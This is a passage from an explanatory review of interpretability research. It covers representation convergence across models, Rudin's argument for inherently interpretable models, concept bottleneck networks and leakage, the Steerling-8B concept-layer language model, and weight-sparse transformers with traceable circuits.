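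Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar internal representations, while weak models varied. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models photographs from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models, although neither kind had to train on the other's data. The score measures how many of an item's 10 nearest neighbours in one model are also among its 10 nearest in the other. The highest score was about 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 items, chance would give about 0.01, so the similarity is clearly real, but most neighbours still differ. The researchers leave open whether the gap is noise or a major difference.

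They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations a and b tend to occur close together in time. Its best solution is to give them vectors whose dot product is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If every photograph and every caption captured an event completely, these probabilities would be the same for photographs and captions, and so would the dot products. Real captions leave a lot out. Agreement between vision and language models rose when the captions were more detailed, which is consistent with the argument. But even identical dot products determine the vectors only up to a rotation or reflection, so two models could have the same dot products while only one had readable neurons.

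Later tests have mostly questioned how to measure convergence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) point out that similarity scores can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence. For example, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 10-layer models give 100 chances of a high score, while two 40-layer models give 1,600. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the items so that they no longer correspond across the models, then measuring how much similarity remains by chance.

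*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of items. The trend remained for measures based on neighbours, so larger models increasingly agreed on which items were close together, but not on how far apart they were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best match across layers can itself make the overall trend disappear. They consider it an open question whether models converge in their overall arrangement.

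Agreement between vision and language models also depends on how many items are in the test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number from 1,024 to millions and found that agreement on a small, fixed number of neighbours fell, while agreement between models of the same kind was unaffected. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a dog on a beach may be any other dog. A collection of millions has many dogs on beaches, so the two models have to agree on finer details. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories more than fine distinctions. The paper also found that the trend levels off among newer, stronger language models.

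*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but sees no consensus about what models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. A more modest reading is that models learn similar statistics because similar processes produced their data. Whether people share those representations matters more for interpretability. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains also approximate the common representation, the factors that make models more alike, such as size and competence, should also make them more like brains.

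The skull networks don't necessarily contradict the convergence results. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applies to systems that must do many tasks well and allows that special-purpose systems may not converge. A network that draws one skull is highly specialised. But even if large models converge, their internal structure could still be fractured. Two language models could both represent sums about chickens as similar to sums about pencils, while each still used a separate circuit for adding up animals.

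## Networks built to be readable

If many different networks can perform equally well, some are probably much easier to read than others, and engineers could aim for one of those. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they should, at least when a model's decisions seriously affect people's lives. Engineers usually deploy an opaque model and fit a separate, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that if the simpler model matched the opaque one everywhere, nobody would need the opaque one. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users may not know where.

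Even a model that closely matches a system's outputs can misrepresent how the system works. Suppose a system predicts whether someone will be arrested again using age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so a simpler model based on race could predict the system's outputs fairly well, even though the system does not use race. Rudin thinks something like this may have happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict rearrest, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

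Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. If each input has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of completed forms will contain at least one error. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody may use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

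This is a strong argument for court records, where each column already has a clear meaning. It is harder to apply to photographs or text, where no column records "wing" or "sarcasm", so a readable model has to compute its concepts before it can apply simple rules to them. The objection to explanations is also limited to separate models that imitate the whole original. Someone who traces a circuit inside a network may describe one behaviour accurately without building a substitute model.

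### Concepts between input and answer

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun et al., 2025) sorts networks with built-in explanations into five families, which expose the importance of inputs, transparent functions, concepts, typical examples or logical rules. The best-known design in the concept family is the concept bottleneck model, from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020). One stage of the model scores the input on concepts that people have chosen and labelled, and the next computes the answer from those scores alone.

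Suppose a network grades knee arthritis from 0 to 3 with the formula

grade = 1.8 × (joint narrowing) + 1.2 × (bone spurs)

where both concept scores run from 0 to 1. For one x-ray, the network scores narrowing at 0.5 and spurs at 1, which gives a grade of 2.1. A radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0. The grade falls to 0.9. In an ordinary network, a probe might find "bone spurs" in the activations, but the radiologist would have no obvious way to change that concept alone.

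Engineers can train the stages independently, using the true labels as inputs to the answer stage, or sequentially, using the concept stage's predictions. They can also train both jointly by minimising

loss = answer loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

A larger λ puts more weight on predicting the concepts accurately. Koh and colleagues tested all three methods on knee X-rays with 10 labelled concepts and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts.

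| Network | Typical error in x-ray grade (0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but it did on the birds. The researchers simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their labels, which cut the typical x-ray error to about 0.3.

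The bottleneck also reduced the network's reliance on background as a shortcut. In another experiment, the researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then switched the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and the network is less likely to learn to associate it with any one of them.

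### Leakage

A concept score can carry more information than its label suggests, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the severity of arthritis also depends on age, which is not on the list of concepts. A jointly trained network could score a bone spur at 0.95 in a younger patient and 0.99 in an older one. Someone reading the scores would see "bone spur" both times, but a flexible answer stage could use the difference. If a radiologist then set the score to 1, the correction would erase the information about age.

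Koh and colleagues did not measure leakage, but one of their results fits this pattern. When they set λ to only 0.01 on the x-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. Independent training offers some protection against leakage, because the answer stage is trained without the predicted scores and so cannot learn a code hidden in them. But on the birds, the independently trained network misidentified more photographs than the jointly trained one. Sequential training did no better than independent training, even though it lets the answer stage adapt to imperfect scores. Most of the joint network's advantage therefore seems to come from letting the answer loss reshape the concept scores, which is also how leakage arises.

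A concept score can also track something other than the concept it is named for. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the concepts in such models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, so a network could recognise a crow by its beak and then report black wings without using the wings. The 2021 study relied on after-the-fact explanations of the kind Rudin distrusts, so its result also calls for some caution. Still, training a neuron to match a label does not guarantee that the label describes what the neuron responds to.

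Concept whitening is a less restrictive design. It replaces a normalisation layer with one that removes the correlations between the layer's axes and gives every axis the same variance. Any rotation preserves both properties, so training can choose a rotation in which examples of each labelled concept strongly activate a separate axis. This puts the chosen concepts where people can find them. Later layers can also use the unlabelled axes, so the network's answer doesn't have to depend on the labelled concepts.

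### A language model with a concept layer

A language model needs far more than the 112 concepts that may be enough for birds. Madsen and colleagues used an automated system to label more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, and then trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. It seems to be the largest language model yet with a built-in concept layer. Guide Labs, the company behind it, announced its release in *Steerling-8B* (2026). Unlike most language models, which write strictly from left to right, the model fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64.

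The concept layer sits between the transformer and the output. It rewrites the transformer's final vector as

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each known concept has a vector Kᵢ and an activity kᵢ. Each "unknown" concept, which has no label, likewise has a vector Uⱼ and an activity uⱼ. There are three times as many unknown concepts as known ones. The remainder, ε, is whatever is not captured by the concepts. The output step is linear, so the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder. For example, a score of 5 for "goal" might consist of 3 from "football", 1.5 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the remainder.

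This arithmetic explains only the last step. How the transformer arrived at "football" may be as obscure as in any other model, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim to have made the whole model understandable. They report that concepts supply 87.6% of the contributions' total size, but this figure includes the unknown concepts. They also say the design avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector, but to save space they confined the vectors for the roughly 100,000 unknown concepts to 256 dimensions, so these vectors must overlap heavily.

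Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, mostly from 2023 and 2024, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 46.4%, compared with 65.4% for Llama 3 8B. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so these gaps do not measure how much the concept layer alone lowers scores.

Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training small models with and without the layer on the same data. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. The evidence suggests this but isn't precise. In the smallest models, the concept layer held about 89% of all the weights, which raised their loss and made the improvement with scale look steeper. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that models with concepts would eventually have a lower loss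 than ordinary ones, which seems unlikely. The drop in capability was clearer when the researchers removed ε so that everything had to pass through the concepts, and it was large enough that they kept ε.

The concept layer did not automatically give people control, either. Adding a concept's vector to the activations should make the model write about that concept, but after the main training run, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. The researchers then trained the model to respond to such edits. On a steering test, the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. On a combined measure, steering now worked about as well as asking for the concept in the prompt had before the extra training.

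Leakage is a risk here too. Early in training, Madsen and colleagues often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, which limits leakage. By the end, the model used only its own predictions, as it must on unlabelled text. Their measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 after they trained the model to follow instructions, so the two sets had become harder to separate.

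### Encouraging readable neurons without labels

Engineers can also constrain the form of a network and leave it to training to choose the concepts. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic changed the nonlinearity in a transformer's MLP blocks to a softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's input by its share of a softmax over the whole layer:

outputᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

With four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become roughly (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The unit therefore favours features represented by one neuron over features spread across many. The researchers found that people could readily explain a larger share of the neurons, with little loss in performance.

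They cautioned that the change might make some features easier to read by hiding others. They had added a normalisation step after the nonlinearity to preserve performance, and this step can enlarge small activations again. The network could therefore still use features spread across many weakly active neurons, which someone looking at the strongest activations would probably miss.

### Transformers with almost no connections

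In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI constrained the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. When each neuron has so few connections, a concept cannot easily spread across the network. The researchers also limited the activations, but only to about one in four.

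They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a chosen loss, usually 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. During this search, they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

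One task is to close a string. A Python string can open with a single or a double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. The model does this as follows:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP block writes two numbers to the residual stream. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the number that detects both kinds of mark to locate the opening one.
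3. The head copies the other number to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark comes next.

Attention here is a weighted average whose weights grow exponentially with a score. If the opening mark scored 8 and each of 20 other tokens scored 0, the mark would receive e⁸/(e⁸ + 20), or 99.3%, of the weight, so the head would copy the mark's number almost exactly.

The full circuit has 12 nodes (such as neurons and places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections, so even here most of them lie outside the circuit. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning throughout the training text.

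Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for one open bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would cause the opposite mistake. Tests confirmed both predictions. Few explanations of a network's parts have predicted such specific failures of the whole network. But the researchers chose the circuits they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work.

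### What sparsity costs

With the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The researchers think models trained this way are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

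The sixteenfold difference in circuit size may also overstate how much simpler the sparse models are. Gao and colleagues count individual channels of the residual stream, and little in a dense transformer's training pushes its features to align with those channels. A dense model could use the same two quote features but spread each over hundreds of channels, which would make its circuit look much larger. Some of the benefit of sparsity may therefore come from aligning features with axes people can inspect, as in concept whitening, rather than from simplifying the computation. One could test this by learning better axes for the dense model and counting its connections again.

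Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They found the activation that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar edit to the activation for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model contains something like the same features, though the researchers trained the sparse model to match it. They call this work preliminary, and suggest building bridges for narrow but important behaviours such as deception instead of trying to explain a whole frontier model.

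### Does design create concepts or expose them?

If ordinary training already produces a concept, a designer needs only to make it visible. Koh and colleagues gathered early evidence on this by training linear probes on their standard networks, which had not been trained on concept labels. On the x-rays, the probes' concept scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true ones, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck. The standard network therefore contained much of the information about these concepts, but training on the labels made the scores more accurate. The probes do not show whether the standard network used the information.

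Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) compared prescribed concepts with discovered ones more directly in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ordinary image networks and tested how well the dictionary entries predicted the scores of a concept bottleneck. With ResNet-50, a standard classifier, the entries explained 96% of the variance in the bottleneck's scores on bird photographs. An untrained, random dictionary explained 85%, so the 96% alone is not strong evidence that training had found the prescribed concepts anyway. On ImageNet, the gap was much larger, 71% against 32%.

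Individual entries rarely matched individual concepts. A score for such matches, with a maximum of 1, was 0.08 on the birds and 0.21 on ImageNet. The discovered concepts could still be meaningful, because the score averages over the whole dictionary, and any entry that represents something missing from the prescribed list lowers it. The results suggest that an ordinary network usually contains the information behind the prescribed concepts, but doesn't divide it up the way people would.

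The two approaches can also be combined. In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained a network on broad concepts only, then used a sparse autoencoder to look for finer ones within them. In pictures of kitchens, it found ingredients such as apples and then varieties such as red apples, although the training labels included neither. The researchers then trained a new network using these discoveries as labels. For the discovered ingredients, the new network scored a picture containing the ingredient above one without it about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This average excludes discoveries that matched nothing on a list prepared in advance, so it doesn't measure how many of the discoveries people would recognise.

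The new network identified 73% of birds correctly, compared with 65% for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 80% for an unconstrained network. The gain over the ordinary bottleneck probably comes from representing each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score, because an earlier design that did this without discovered concepts reached 76%. The discovered concepts allow finer explanations and corrections but did not make the network better at identifying birds.

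Steerling-8B also learned concepts that its designers did not prescribe. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of the model's unlabelled concepts, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Training probably produced these for the same reasons it produces them in ordinary models, but the concept layer gave researchers a place to look for them.

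None of these comparisons can fully separate what the network learned from the concept labels from what it would have learned without them. One could test this by training concept bottlenecks on both natural concepts and arbitrary ones, such as "a lamp or a zebra, but not both", matched for how often they occur. If the network learned both kinds from equally few labelled examples, the labels would be creating most of the concept structure. If it needed far fewer examples for the natural concepts, ordinary training was probably producing them already.
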